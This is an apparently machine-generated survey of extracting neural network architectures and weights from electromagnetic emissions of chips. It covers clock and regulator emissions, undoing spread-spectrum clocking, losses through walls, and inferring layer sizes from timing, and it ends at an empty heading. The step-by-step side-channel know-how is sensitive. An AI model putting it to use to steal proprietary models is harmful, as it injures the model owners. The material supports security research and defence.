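# Extracting neural network models from electromagnetic emissions, at close range and through walls: threat models and countermeasures

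## Neural networks, chips and what a side channel is

A working computer chip gives off weak electromagnetic signals that vary with the computation it performs. Researchers have recorded these signals from chips running neural networks and used them to infer a network's design and, under much narrower conditions, to recover some of the numbers set during training. Companies often guard both as trade secrets because, as Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues (2023) explain in *BarraCUDA*, training a useful network takes a specialised dataset, scarce expertise and often days or weeks of computing on expensive hardware. Anyone who can extract the network from a finished product avoids most of this.

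### The parts of a network

One example of a neural network is the small image classifier in the documentation of PyTorch, a popular software library for building networks. It takes a 32-by-32-pixel greyscale picture of a handwritten digit and outputs ten scores, one for each digit from 0 to 9. The digit with the highest score is its answer. The design closely follows LeNet-5, which according to Dive into Deep Learning's *LeNet* had error rates below 1% on handwritten digits by 1998. Banks used variants of LeNet-5 to read the amounts on cheques.

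The picture passes through a series of layers, each of which transforms the output of the one before. The first two are convolutional. A convolutional layer slides a small grid of numbers, called a kernel, across the picture. At each position it multiplies every pixel under the grid by the number in that cell, then adds up the products along with one further number, the bias:

c = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b

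Here the x's are the pixels, the w's are the numbers in the kernel and b is the bias. The last three layers are fully connected, so each output is the same kind of weighted sum, taken over all the layer's inputs. The steps between the layers are simple and have no learned numbers. The activation function ReLU, for example, replaces negative values with zero, and pooling shrinks the picture by keeping one value from each small patch.

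| Layer | Form | Learned numbers | Multiplications per picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional 1 | 6 kernels of 5×5 | 156 | 117,600 |
| Convolutional 2 | 16 kernels of 5×5, each across 6 channels | 2,416 | 240,000 |
| Fully connected 1 | 400 inputs, 120 outputs | 48,120 | 48,000 |
| Fully connected 2 | 120 inputs, 84 outputs | 10,164 | 10,080 |
| Fully connected 3 | 84 inputs, 10 outputs | 850 | 840 |

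The architecture is the number, types and order of the layers, together with each layer's hyperparameters, such as the kernel size, the stride (how far the kernel moves at each step) and the number of outputs. A person chooses the hyperparameters before training. The weights are the 61,706 learned numbers in the third column, including biases. Training adjusts them over many labelled examples, and they then stay fixed. Inference is running the trained network on a new picture, and it is normally the only stage an eavesdropper can observe on a deployed product.

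Someone who knows the architecture of this classifier can rebuild it in a few lines of code, but the copy will start with random weights and get about one digit in ten right, no better than guessing. The architecture also doesn't determine what a network is for. Dive into Deep Learning, for example, runs practically the same layers on small pictures of clothing. To get a working digit reader, an attacker still has to find training data and train the network, or obtain the 61,706 numbers some other way. Weights are not much use without the architecture either, because the attacker doesn't know where each number belongs. Horváth, Lauret and colleagues (2024) surveyed physical attacks in *SoK* and found that every method for extracting weights either recovers the architecture first or assumes that the attacker already knows it. They also list the input as a target. If the input is a medical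 scan, it may be the most sensitive thing on the device.

The last column of the table depends only on the architecture, so different weights would give the same counts. The first convolutional layer has 156 learned numbers but does 117,600 multiplications, because it reuses the same kernels at 784 positions. The first fully connected layer has about 300 times as many learned numbers and does less than half as many multiplications. The amount of work in each layer therefore reveals something about the architecture and almost nothing about the weights, which is one reason attackers have had more success recovering architectures than weights.

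### How a GPU runs the network

Most large networks run on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do many simple calculations at once. The computer's main processor hands the GPU one short program after another. NVIDIA's *Programming Model*, the chip maker's guide for programmers, calls such a program a kernel and starting it a launch. Convolutional layers also have kernels, so here "GPU kernel" means the program and "kernel size" means the dimensions of a convolutional kernel's grid.

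For the digit classifier, the sequence might be a convolution, a ReLU, a pooling step, another convolution and so on, with a GPU kernel for each, though some software merges neighbouring steps. Maia, Xiao and colleagues (2021) point out in *Can one hear the shape of a neural network?* that the GPU synchronises between steps. An activation that follows a pooling step, for example, begins only once the pooling is complete, and the GPU idles briefly in between. The network's layers therefore appear in time as separate stretches of work, in order.

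Operations are much less ordered within a single GPU kernel, which runs as many parallel threads, each working on its own piece of the data. The first layer of the classifier produces 6 × 28 × 28 = 4,704 output values, and a simple implementation could give each value a thread. The hardware groups threads into warps of 32 that carry out the same instruction together, so 4,704 threads would make 147 warps. Warps belong to larger blocks, and each block runs on one of the GPU's streaming multiprocessors, the units that do the arithmetic. NVIDIA does not guarantee the order in which the blocks run. A signal from the whole chip therefore mixes many calculations, and their timing can shift from one run to the next. This makes it much harder to find one weight in one multiplication, but has little effect on detecting a convolution and measuring how long it lasted.

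The weights sit in memory chips beside the processor, and each GPU kernel reads its inputs from memory and writes its results back. NVIDIA's *GPU Performance Background User's Guide* gives the example of a fully connected layer with 1,024 inputs and 4,096 outputs. With a single input, the layer performs about one arithmetic operation for every byte it moves. The V100, the data-centre GPU in the example, can perform between 40 and 139 operations in the time it takes to move a byte, depending on where the byte comes from, so the arithmetic units spend most of their time waiting for data. With a batch of 512 inputs, the same layer performs 315 operations per byte and the arithmetic becomes the bottleneck. ReLU performs a quarter of an operation per byte. Layers therefore differ in how they load the chip as well as in how long they run, and the batch size affects both.

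Where the chip sits matters as much as its design. An edge device runs the network where the data are produced, in a camera, a car or a drone. Horvath and colleagues studied two of NVIDIA's Jetson edge devices, one with a single streaming multiprocessor and one with eight. The A100, a data-centre GPU, has 108 and can move up to 2,039 gigabytes a second to and from its memory. Microcontrollers, the cheap processors inside sensors and appliances, are at the bottom of the range. Kiri, De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues (2026) note in *VECODI* that such chips have tens of kilobytes of protected memory. Even the digit classifier would need about 62 kilobytes at one byte per weight.

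An edge device also belongs to somebody else, who can open the case, choose what the camera sees and take measurements for weeks. Other people may get close to it too. Horváth, Lauret and colleagues imagine a hospital employee who attaches a probe to a portable ultrasound machine. A server sits in a guarded building among many others like it and may be serving several customers at once, so results from an opened edge device on a laboratory bench apply poorly to servers.

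### Side channels, physical and logical

A side channel is a by-product of computation, such as timing, power draw or radiation, that reveals something about what the chip computes. A trace is a recording of such a signal during one or more runs. In *Differential Power Analysis* (1999), Kocher, Jaffe and Jun give the example of a one-millisecond operation sampled five million times a second, which yields a trace of 5,000 points.

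Power draw and electromagnetic emission are physical side channels, which an attacker measures with an instrument. Logical side channels arise from the way a computer shares and manages its resources, and the attacker usually observes them with software. One example is the cache, a small, fast memory that several programs on the same machine may share. When one program loads data into the cache, it pushes out data belonging to another, which can detect this by timing its own reads. *Cache Telepathy* (2020) uses this effect to help recover a network's architecture, since inference consists largely of matrix multiplications that go through the cache in regular blocks. Chips also keep performance counters for programmers, which are running totals of events such as memory reads, and a spying program can sometimes read them. Both methods require the attacker's code to run on the victim's machine,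 or at least on hardware that the two share.

Bus snooping doesn't fit neatly into either group. The attacker needs physical access to tap the wiring between processor and memory, but the information obtained is digital, consisting of the addresses and the volume of data. The surveys also classify channels differently. Horváth, Lauret and colleagues class timing as physical, while *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (2026) groups it with caches. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (2025) distinguishes software channels from hardware channels, and counts hardware faults as hardware channels. All of these schemes class electromagnetic emission as physical or as hardware. An attacker who only listens to it needs no account or code on the victim's machine, though many attacks also require control over the inputs, or at least knowledge of them.

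Copying a model by querying it is a different kind of attack. The attacker uses the product as any customer would, sends it many inputs and trains a surrogate model on the answers. To copy the digit classifier, the attacker would submit thousands of pictures and record the ten scores for each. The surrogate may have quite different layers and weights from the original and still give similar answers. The attack works over the internet, and the provider can hinder it by limiting the number of queries. Kiri and colleagues build such a limit into their system, so the device runs the network only as often as the model's provider has authorised. This limit also caps the number of traces an attacker can collect, but it does not reduce the chip's emissions during the authorised runs.

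The two routes can also support each other. Batina, Bhasin and colleagues (2019) observe in *CSI NN* that an attacker has to choose what kind of network to train as the substitute, and that a side channel can supply the information needed to choose. Querying alone had been less effective at this. Maia and colleagues (2021) found that it could narrow down a network's family but had not recovered its full structure.

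### From cipher machines to neural networks

Eavesdropping on machines through their emissions goes back at least to the Second World War. In 1943 a researcher at a Bell laboratory noticed that an oscilloscope in a distant part of the room showed a spike each time a cipher machine advanced a step. The spikes revealed the message that the machine was enciphering. The US Army's Signal Corps doubted that anyone could exploit this in the field, so Bell's engineers set up in a building about 80 feet from its cipher centre in New York. They recorded for about an hour and produced roughly 75% of the text three or four hours later. Bell then built a shielded machine, but the Signal Corps rejected it, partly because it trapped heat and was hard to maintain. The Signal Corps instead warned commanders to control a zone about 100 feet across.

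The story comes from *TEMPEST*, a 1972 article in the National Security Agency's in-house journal. TEMPEST was also the agency's cover name for the problem. Information Security News reported the article's declassification in 2008. Between those years, researchers outside government found similar leaks on their own.

Their best-known result is differential power analysis, which Kocher and colleagues published in 1999. The targets were chips such as those in smart cards, which hold a secret key and use it to encrypt data. Some secrets were visible in a single power trace, a recording of the chip's power use over time, but others had an effect far smaller than the noise, so the method averages many traces. The attacker records many encryptions and guesses six bits of the key, which have only 64 possible values. For each guess, the attacker predicts whether a particular bit inside the chip was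 0 or 1 during each encryption, sorts the traces into two groups accordingly, and subtracts one group's average from the other's. A wrong guess sorts the traces more or less at random, so the difference shrinks towards zero as traces accumulate. With the right guess, the difference has spikes at the moments when the chip handled that bit. Repeating the procedure recovers the rest of the key. Kocher and colleagues used it to extract keys from almost 50 products.

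They also said that an ordinary AM radio could pick up strong signals from many cryptographic devices. Two years later, *ElectroMagnetic Analysis (EMA)* (2001) reported that measuring a processor's radiated field gave results at least as good as measuring its power consumption, so an attacker no longer had to wire anything into the power supply.

Attacks on neural networks came later, and the first ones had various goals. *I Know What You See* (2018) describes recovering a network's input, a picture of a handwritten digit, from the power draw of an accelerator chip. Hua and colleagues had meanwhile reverse-engineered two well-known networks through memory and timing leaks. Batina and colleagues mention both attacks in *CSI NN*, which is often cited as the first work of its kind. They claim only that, as far as they knew, nobody had yet used power or electromagnetic leakage with the network's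 architecture as the main target. They recovered both architecture and weights from small networks on microcontrollers. By 2024, a survey by Horváth, Lauret and colleagues listed more than two dozen physical attacks on neural networks.

Side-channel methods from cryptography can be adapted to neural networks, but a network has far more secret data to recover. The cipher that Kocher and colleagues attacked has a 56-bit key, whereas the digit classifier, tiny by present standards, has nearly half a million bits of weights even at one byte per weight.

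### Why encrypting the stored model is not enough

A manufacturer can encrypt the model in a device's permanent storage, block the debugging port and prevent anyone from reading out the program. These measures work against a thief who copies the contents of the memory chip. Batina and colleagues assume these protections are in place and present side channels as the way around them.

Encrypting the stored weights stops protecting them when the device runs the network. An ordinary multiplier cannot use an encrypted weight, so the device first decrypts the weights into working memory. It then sends them to the arithmetic units, where the switching of the transistors depends on their true values. Encrypting the file does not hide the architecture either, because the layers run in the same order and do the same amount of work however the file was stored. Homomorphic encryption, which computes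 on data that remain encrypted, would keep the weights hidden during the arithmetic, but it is far slower than ordinary computation.

Many chips also offer a trusted execution environment, an isolated area that other software on the device cannot read, though its circuits still emit electromagnetic radiation. Kiri and colleagues use one to keep a model secret even when an attacker completely controls the device's ordinary software. They exclude physical side channels from their threat model, as is standard for this technology, and say that such attacks need separate countermeasures.

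## How a chip's computation becomes a radio signal

A chip computes by switching transistors on and off, and each switch moves a little charge through the wiring. The current in a wire creates a magnetic field around it. When the current changes, so does the field, and part of the energy can leave the wire as a radio wave. Any wire with a changing current therefore acts as an antenna, though usually an inefficient one. The wave drives a tiny current in any antenna it reaches, which a receiver amplifies and records.

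Individual calculations produce small, irregular currents, and a GPU does thousands of calculations at once, so the radio signals from these currents rarely travel far. An antenna across a room usually picks up a strong, regular oscillation that the machine produces anyway, which the chip's work makes slightly stronger or weaker. Radio engineers call the oscillation a carrier and the variation in its strength amplitude modulation, the method AM radio stations use to transmit sound.

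### Clocks and voltage regulators as carriers

Callan, Zajić and Prvulovic (2015), in *FASE*, searched for carriers in a desktop computer and three laptops. They ran a program that alternated between reading main memory and reading the small cache on the processor chip, about 43,000 times a second. If memory activity modulates a carrier, extra peaks appear about 43 kHz above and below it. When the researchers changed the alternation rate slightly, these peaks moved by the same amount, while radio stations and other unrelated signals stayed at the same frequencies. The researchers then held small probes near the circuit board to find where each carrier came from.

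Some of the strongest emissions came from voltage regulators. A regulator turns a supply of 12 volts or more into the one or two volts that a chip needs by switching the supply on and off several hundred thousand times a second. When the chip draws more current, the regulator keeps the switch on for a larger part of each cycle, so the strength of the emission changes with the chip's power draw.

Clocks, the regular pulses that keep the parts of a circuit in step, are the other main source. The memory clock's emission grows stronger with heavier memory traffic because more current switches in time with the clock. The emission from memory refresh, the periodic rewriting that keeps data in memory from fading, is instead strongest when the memory is idle, probably because traffic delays the refresh commands and upsets their rhythm. The processor's clock gave only a weak emission, and Callan and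 colleagues saw no change in it when the processor's activity changed.

### The carrier multiplied by the activity

The simplest model of such an emission is a product:

s(t) = carrier(t) × activity(t)

Here s(t) is the emission at time t. The carrier is a steady oscillation, cos(2πft + φ), with frequency f and phase φ, the point in the cycle at which it starts. The activity is the oscillation's strength, which changes far more slowly than the oscillation itself. In *Peering Inside the Black-Box*, Xiao, Feng and colleagues use this model for a GPU running a neural network and represent the activity as a series of steps, one for each memory access.

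The activity doesn't usually fall to zero, since the clock keeps running when the memory is quiet. Suppose that traffic rises and falls smoothly g times a second, so that activity(t) = 1 + m cos(2πgt), where m is the fraction by which the strength varies. With φ set to zero, multiplying out gives

s(t) = cos(2πft) + (m/2) cos(2π(f + g)t) + (m/2) cos(2π(f − g)t)

The first term is the bare carrier. The other two are the sidebands, the extra peaks that Callan and colleagues looked for, and they contain all the information about the activity. In *Path Loss Prediction for Electromagnetic Side-Channel Signals*, Zajic, Prvulovic and Chu (2017) measured the sidebands of a simple processor at 20 to 30 decibels below the carrier. Decibels (dB) express a power ratio as ten times its base-10 logarithm, so the sidebands had between a hundredth and a thousandth of the carrier's power. In the formula,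 this means the carrier's strength varies by roughly 6% to 20%. An easily detectable carrier may therefore have much weaker sidebands.

The receiver recovers the chip's activity by shifting the signal down in frequency until the carrier sits at zero, which leaves only the changing signal strength, recorded as a trace. A receiver that covers a few megahertz can follow changes lasting a fraction of a microsecond, during which a GPU running at 2.5 GHz completes several hundred clock cycles. The trace can show when a network layer starts and finishes, but it blurs together everything that happens within those cycles.

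Xiao and colleagues compared the emission from a GPU with a record of its memory reads and writes. The two rose and fell together over the whole run but differed in detail, because other parts of the chip also affect the emission. The model also leaves out other kinds of modulation. One laptop in the *FASE* experiments had a regulator whose frequency changed with the load, and *PhaseSCA* describes how changes in phase helped recover a full encryption key.

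### The memory clock of a graphics card

In *Graphics Peeping Unit*, Zhan, Zhang and colleagues looked for carriers in six graphics cards, three from AMD and three from NVIDIA. When such cards have little to do, they save energy by dropping to a lower performance level with slower clocks. As the researchers moved each card between levels, the emission from its memory clock appeared and disappeared at the matching frequencies. They could hardly find any emission from the core clock, which times the arithmetic units.

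The switching between levels alone leaks information, because different tasks make the card change level at different times. Zhan and colleagues opened 50 popular websites 50 times each at each of several antenna positions and trained a classifier on the recordings. On recordings from new positions up to a metre away, the classifier identified the right site 64% to 85% of the time, depending on the card and operating system, compared with 2% for guessing. When trained on recordings made at longer range, it reached 93% at six metres from one NVIDIA card. The attacker in these tests knew that the site was one of the 50 and had the same type of card to train on.

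Fixing the card at one performance level to prevent this switching made the leak worse on NVIDIA cards. A new emission appeared at one eighth of the memory's data rate, and its strength followed the volume of reads and writes. On an RTX 3060, the classifier's accuracy rose from 64% to 89%. Zhan and colleagues suggest that the new emission reveals what happens within each burst of work, whereas the switching reveals little more than when a burst starts and ends. They found nothing similar on AMD cards. They don't know which circuit is responsible, but they guess that it is another clock in the memory system, because the clock that times the data transfers runs at half or a quarter of the data rate. When they reported the findings, NVIDIA said it would take them into account in future designs, and AMD said its engineers had found no effective fix.

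A user rarely fixes the performance level by hand, but a neural network has much the same effect. Liang, Zhan and colleagues, in *CLAIRVOYANCE*, found that when a network starts running on an NVIDIA card, the card moves to a high level and stays there. For the RTX 2080, a gaming card, the memory transfer rate at that level is 13,600 MHz, or 13.6 billion transfers a second on each data line. The useful emission should therefore be at

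13,600 MHz ÷ 8 = 1,700 MHz

Liang and colleagues found a clear signal around 1,700 MHz when the card was running a network, but not when it was idle. They then used this signal to recover network architectures.

Emissions also appear far from this frequency. Xiao and colleagues detected the same inference at 5 to 6 GHz, on cards whose memory clocks run above 6 GHz. They attribute this to abrupt steps in memory traffic, which spread energy to either side of the carrier. In their formula, however, the amplitude is inversely proportional to the distance from the carrier, so little should remain a gigahertz away. Because clock pulses are square rather than smooth, they also produce emissions at multiples of their frequency, called harmonics. Harmonics of slower clocks may account for part of the signal that Xiao and colleagues received.

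### Spread-spectrum clocking

The emission at 1,700 MHz is a comb of lines several megahertz wide because engineers deliberately spread it. An ordinary clock concentrates its power at one frequency, where it can interfere with other equipment. American and European rules limit what a product may emit, and as *Intentional Clock Modulation* explains, the limits apply to the highest peak at any one frequency. To lower that peak, Hardin, Fessler and Bush, three engineers at the printer maker Lexmark, proposed varying the clock's frequency slightly so that its power covers a band (*Spread spectrum clock generation for the reduction of radiated emissions*, 1994). According to Kenneth Wyatt, who has written a history of the technique, they demonstrated it in a prototype printer at the symposium where they presented the paper.

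Callan and colleagues give the example of a 333 MHz memory clock that sweeps down to 332 MHz and back every 100 microseconds. In the graphics cards that Zhan and colleagues tested, the sweep repeats 30,000 to 33,000 times a second and covers at least 4 MHz. Sweeping the clock splits its emission into at least 121 lines. If the power were divided equally among the lines, each would be about 21 dB weaker than the emission of an unswept clock, but the total power would be the same.

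An eavesdropper can gather this power back together. Liang and colleagues write the clock's frequency at time t as f + K p(t), where p(t) is the repeating pattern of the sweep and K sets its size. Varying the frequency in this way has the same effect as multiplying the original signal by

θ(t) = exp(j2π ∫ K p(t) dt)

where j is the square root of −1 and the integral runs from the start of the recording to time t. The magnitude of θ(t) is always one, so the sweep shifts the signal's phase and leaves its strength, where the information is, unchanged. Dividing the recording by θ(t) undoes the sweep. Manufacturers don't publish the pattern, but it repeats, and an attacker can learn it from another card of the same type.

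For the RTX 2080, the reversal concentrated the emission into about 0.4 MHz, so a filter could remove much more of the surrounding noise. In a recording made from two metres away through an office wall, the reversal brought out a convolutional layer that was hard to recognise in the raw trace and that filtering alone had obscured. An eavesdropper can reverse a clock's sweep because, unlike the spreading used in military radios, it doesn't depend on a secret sequence. The sweep was designed to pass an interference test, and it still serves that purpose.

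### Near field and far field

In the near field, close to a source, most of the field's energy flows back into the circuit during each cycle, and the field fades very fast with distance. Farther out, in the far field, a radio wave remains and fades more slowly. For a source much smaller than the wavelength λ, the near field gives way to the far field at around λ/2π, or about a sixth of a wavelength.

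The boundary of the near field therefore depends on the frequency. At 215 kHz, which is typical of a voltage regulator, the wavelength is about 1.4 km and the near field extends about 220 metres. Zajic and colleagues measured emissions at this frequency out to three metres. In their best model, one part of the power fell with the fourth power of distance and another with the sixth, so doubling the distance reduces the power by between 12 and 18 dB. At about 1 GHz and 2.6 GHz, the power fell with the square of the distance, as it does for a radio wave in open space, so doubling the distance reduced it by only 6 dB. Memory clocks run in this gigahertz range, which is one reason they matter most for eavesdropping from across a room.

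Another common formula puts the boundary at

R = 2D²/λ

where D is the largest dimension of the source. Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues (2026), in *Kraken*, apply it to an RTX 4090. They take D as 2.5 cm, the size of the die (the piece of silicon that holds the circuits), and λ as about 12 cm, which gives an R of about 1 cm. They caution that the die may not be the part that radiates.

The formula doesn't suit a source this small. It gives the distance at which waves from the centre and edge of an antenna arrive almost in step, which is the right test for a dish many wavelengths across, but the die is only a fifth of a wavelength wide. For a source of this size, λ/2π is the better guide. It gives 1.9 cm, so a probe at 1 cm would still be in the near field. A full wavelength, 12 cm, would be a safer minimum distance for the far field.

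If the whole card radiates, D is 30 cm and the formula gives 1.5 metres, which is beyond both distances at which Horvath and colleagues measured, 25 cm and one metre. Waves do leave the card at these distances, but their pattern still changes with distance. The finding that an antenna a metre away picks up the emission still holds, but the signal at ten metres should not be estimated from the one at 25 cm without knowing which part radiates.

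### What distance and walls take away

In the far field, the wave's power spreads over a larger sphere as it travels, and the loss between two distances r₁ and r₂ is 20 log₁₀(r₂/r₁) decibels. Moving an antenna from one metre away to six reduces the received power by 15.6 dB, to one thirty-sixth. Indoors the formula is only a guide, since reflections from furniture and walls can strengthen or weaken the signal at a given spot.

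Whether the remaining signal is usable depends on the signal-to-noise ratio, which is the power of the useful signal divided by the power of everything else the antenna receives. Zhan and colleagues counted an emission as detectable if this ratio was at least 7 dB, or about five to one, after processing. With a translucent side panel on the computer case, they could detect all six cards from more than three metres away in almost every direction. Some were still detectable at six metres, the longest distance they could test in their office. An all-metal case shortened the range in some directions, but each card remained detectable at three metres or more in many others.

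The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency that coordinates radio use, publishes formulas for common wall materials, fitted to measurements, in *Effects of building materials and structures on radio-wave propagation* (2025). The table applies these formulas to solid slabs of typical thickness. It assumes that the wave arrives head-on and counts both absorption and reflection.

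| Material | Loss at 1 GHz | Loss at 1.7 GHz | Loss at 6 GHz |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plasterboard (drywall), 2.5 cm | 0.8 dB | 1.4 dB | 1.9 dB |
| Wood, 4 cm | 0.6 dB | 0.8 dB | 1.8 dB |
| Plain glass, 6 mm | 0.5 dB | 1.1 dB | 3.1 dB |
| Concrete, 15 cm | 6.6 dB | 8.7 dB | 21.5 dB |

An office partition or a plain window barely weakens the signal at any of these frequencies. At 1.7 GHz, a concrete wall weakens it about as much as moving the antenna from one metre to 2.7 metres away. Concrete becomes a serious obstacle at higher frequencies. At 5 GHz, which Xiao and colleagues chose for their experiments, the loss is nearly 19 dB.

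Zhan and colleagues also measured the loss through real walls by comparing signals at one metre with and without the wall in between. A 15 cm plaster wall weakened the signal by 0.2 to 1.3 dB, and a concrete wall of about the same thickness weakened it by 4.3 to 8.6 dB. For the AMD cards, which emitted at 2 GHz, the measured loss through concrete was 4 to 7 dB. The ITU formulas predict about 10 dB at that frequency and thickness. Some of the signal may have gone around the wall, for instance through a door.

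### Which operation ran, and on which data

The emission from the memory clock mainly reveals how much data is moving and when. An attacker can use this to tell one layer from the next, but can learn almost nothing about the weights from it or from the amount of work in each layer.

Zhan and colleagues found the same limit when they recorded people typing. Each keystroke makes the graphics card redraw part of the screen, and on the RTX 3060 they could distinguish keystrokes as little as 30 milliseconds apart. But they found no connection between the signal and the key pressed. This kind of leakage depends on the operation the chip performs, so it is suited to recovering a model's architecture.

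Recovering weights requires leakage that depends on the data. The energy used to update a register, a small store inside the arithmetic units, depends on how many of its bits change. The core clock times these changes, so its emission may vary slightly with the weights. Horvath and colleagues recorded at the core clock's frequency for this reason, although they found the emission at the memory's frequency much stronger. They detected an effect of the weights, but a single test took 300,000 traces.

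The evidence on core clocks is less consistent than the evidence on memory clocks. Callan and colleagues saw no modulation of the processor clock in their computers, and Zhan and colleagues could barely detect the core clock of their graphics cards. But Zajic and colleagues measured clear sidebands around harmonics of a processor clock, though on a development board with a very simple processor. Wiring may explain part of the difference between the two clocks. A core clock's wires stay within the die, which is small compared with the wavelength, while memory signals cross the circuit board on longer wires that make better antennas.

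The source of the RTX 4090's emission is uncertain. Horvath and colleagues recorded at 2,565 MHz, the card's standard boost frequency. Under a heavier load, monitoring software showed that the core clock had risen to 2,865 MHz, but there was almost no emission at that frequency, and the leakage at 2,565 MHz continued. The researchers suggest that the clock jumps between the two frequencies, but their measurements don't rule out another component emitting at 2,565 MHz.

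## Recovering a network's architecture at close range

Fully recovering an architecture means identifying the order of the layers, the type and all the hyperparameters of each one, and which layers feed which. Many attacks recover less, often only the order and types of the layers, which researchers call the topology. The most complete results come from sensors within millimetres of a chip or its power cable, although some attacks work from several metres away.

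### Recognising a model and rebuilding one

A reported accuracy is hard to interpret without knowing what the attacker had to work out. In the easiest case, the attacker only needs to recognise which model from a known list is running. This can be enough to recover the architecture, because many developers use published designs. Horváth, Lauret and colleagues point out that an attacker who identifies a published design may be able to use publicly available weights with it.

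Rebuilding a model that the attacker has never seen is harder. The model uses familiar layer types, such as convolution and pooling, but the attacker doesn't know the number, order or sizes of its layers. Ten layers with 100 possible configurations each could make 10²⁰ networks, far too many to record all their emissions in advance, so the attacker has to work out each layer separately.

A model with unfamiliar parts is even harder to recover. If the victim's engineers invented a new kind of layer, the attacker has no recordings of it and may not know that it exists.

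### How layers appear in a trace

On a GPU, the brief idle period between steps appears as a sharp drop in the signal. A microcontroller has no such pauses, but the signal's pattern changes when it switches from multiplying to computing the activation function. The pattern also helps identify the type of layer. According to *Securing Deep Learning Hardware*, convolutions produce repetitive patterns with characteristic peaks and ReLU produces a sharp spike, but counting layers from these repetitions is harder on parallel hardware.

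Sizes show mainly in how long each step lasts. Suppose that a processor runs the digit classifier and that the time for each step is exactly proportional to the work. The attacker knows that the input is a 32×32 greyscale picture. The first convolution lasts as long as 117,600 multiplications, and the ReLU after it, which handles each output once, lasts long enough for 4,704 outputs. Then

117,600 ÷ 4,704 = 25 multiplications per output

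which suggests a 5×5 kernel. Such a kernel fits into the picture at 28 × 28 = 784 positions, and 4,704 ÷ 784 = 6, so the layer has six kernels.

Pooling then shrinks the picture to 14×14, with six channels. The second convolution does 240,000 multiplications for 1,600 outputs, or 150 per output. Divided among six channels, that is 25 again, so this kernel is also 5×5. It fits at 100 positions in the 14×14 picture, so 1,600 outputs require 16 kernels. An error in one layer can show up as a contradiction in the next. If the attacker had counted five kernels in the first layer, the second would appear to use 30 multiplications per channel for each output, which is impossible for a square kernel.

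In real traces, a layer's duration is only roughly proportional to the work it does, especially on a GPU, where a small layer leaves much of the chip idle. The calculation also assumes a square kernel, a stride of 1 and no padding (a border of zeros that many networks add around the picture).

### Counting neurons on a microcontroller

Batina and colleagues attacked two microcontrollers, an 8-bit ATmega328P and a 32-bit ARM Cortex-M3. They opened the package of the 8-bit chip and used a near-field probe. Most of their networks were fully connected. Each neuron in a fully connected layer computes a weighted sum and then applies an activation function.

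These chips compute one neuron at a time, so each neuron appears in the trace as a run of multiplications followed by an activation function. In a network with three hidden layers (the layers between input and output) of 6, 5 and 5 neurons, the researchers could count all 16 neurons by eye. In a larger network on the Cortex-M3, they could also count the 20 multiplications within a single neuron.

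They identified the activation function by its duration. On the 8-bit chip, they timed each of four common functions 2,000 times with random inputs:

| Activation function | Shortest | Longest | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 5.9 µs | 6.1 µs | 6.0 µs |
| Tanh | 52 µs | 211 µs | 185 µs |
| Sigmoid | 152 µs | 222 µs | 189 µs |
| Softmax | 724 µs | 877 µs | 814 µs |

An attacker can identify ReLU or softmax from a single measurement. Tanh and sigmoid take about the same time on average, but their durations vary differently with the input, so the attacker can tell them apart by measuring many inputs.

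The boundaries between layers were harder to find, because a neuron at the end of one layer looks much like a neuron at the start of the next. For each neuron, Batina and colleagues tested whether it belonged to the current layer and took that layer's inputs, or belonged to the next layer and took the outputs of neurons they had already recovered. The correct hypothesis predicted the signal better. But the test works by recovering the neuron's weights, so it helps little on hardware where the weights barely affect the signal.

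The researchers also attacked a small convolutional network. Kurian, Dubey and colleagues (2025) note in *TPUXtract* that this attack recovered weights but did not identify kernel sizes, strides or padding. It therefore did not recover the full architecture of the kind of network that most image products use.

### A sensor on the power cable

Maia and colleagues moved to desktop GPUs and much larger networks. They placed a three-dollar magnetic sensor within a few millimetres of the graphics card's power cable. The current in the cable follows the card's total power draw, so the sensor detects steps of the network but not individual calculations. The attacker doesn't open any chips or run code on the computer. The attacker does need to know the size of the inputs, but not their contents.

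The method first recovers the topology. The researchers recorded 500 networks, some random and some well known, with about 71,000 steps in total. They used the recordings to train a classifier that labels each moment of a trace with the step that produced it. The classifier also uses the signal before and after each moment, which helps because some steps usually follow others. On a Titan V card, it labelled 96.8% of the samples correctly. About three quarters of the samples came from convolutions, which last longest and were the easiest to identify. The classifier did much worse on some short or rare steps. For example, only 37% of the samples it labelled as average pooling were correct.

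The method recovered the exact sequence of steps for 40 of 64 test networks. Maia and colleagues scored each result by counting the steps they would have to add, remove or change to correct it, then dividing by the number of steps in the true network. The average score over all 64 was 0.118. Since the 40 exact matches scored zero, the other 24 must have averaged about 0.31, or roughly one correction for every three steps.

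A second set of small networks then estimates each layer's hyperparameters. Like the calculation for the digit classifier, they use both the layer's main step and the step after it, whose duration depends on the number of outputs. For convolutional layers, these estimates were right 96% to 97% of the time. Even at 97%, if errors were independent, all 50 hyperparameters of a ten-layer network would be right only about one time in five.

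The researchers therefore adjusted all the estimates together. They looked for whole numbers xᵢ that stay as close as possible to the initial estimates xᵢ*, by minimising

Σ (xᵢ − xᵢ*)²

while requiring the layers to fit together. Each layer's output has to match the next layer's input, and each convolution has to satisfy

output = ⌊(input + 2p − d(k − 1) − 1)/s + 1⌋

where p is the padding, k the kernel size, s the stride and d the dilation, or spacing between the kernel's cells, which is usually 1. The brackets mean rounding down. The method also requires k to be odd.

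Suppose the input is 32 pixels wide and the estimates are a 5-pixel kernel, no padding, a stride of 1 and an output 27 pixels wide. These can't all be right, since a 5-pixel kernel would give an output of 28. Changing either the output to 28 or the kernel to 6 would make them consistent, but the method rules out even kernels, so it changes the output. This corrects small errors easily, but if the victim network had used an even kernel, the method would have given a wrong answer.

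Maia and colleagues tested their results by rebuilding seven well-known networks and training the copies on the same small colour photographs as the originals. Most copies scored within a percentage point or two of the originals. A copy of ResNet-101, a network with about a hundred layers, classified 91.9% of the test pictures correctly, against 91.6% for the original. Similar scores don't prove that two architectures are identical, though. The copies of another network, AlexNet, scored about 85% on all four GPUs tested, compared with 82% for the original, so they probably differed from it.

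The attacker can train a classifier without the victim's own card. A classifier trained on one GTX 1080 was 94.5% accurate on another in a different computer. When the training data came from five other cards, accuracy ranged from 61% for an older GTX 960 to 94% for a GTX 1080, which was closely related to some of the five.

The method also needs the GPU to process many inputs at once, about 64 to 96 pictures for networks that handle full-size photographs, because a single picture may not keep the GPU busy long enough to give a clear signal. A camera that analyses one frame at a time would not normally meet this requirement. The method also assumes that the layers mostly follow one another in a line, and it can't reconstruct complicated branching.

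### Picking a model from a list

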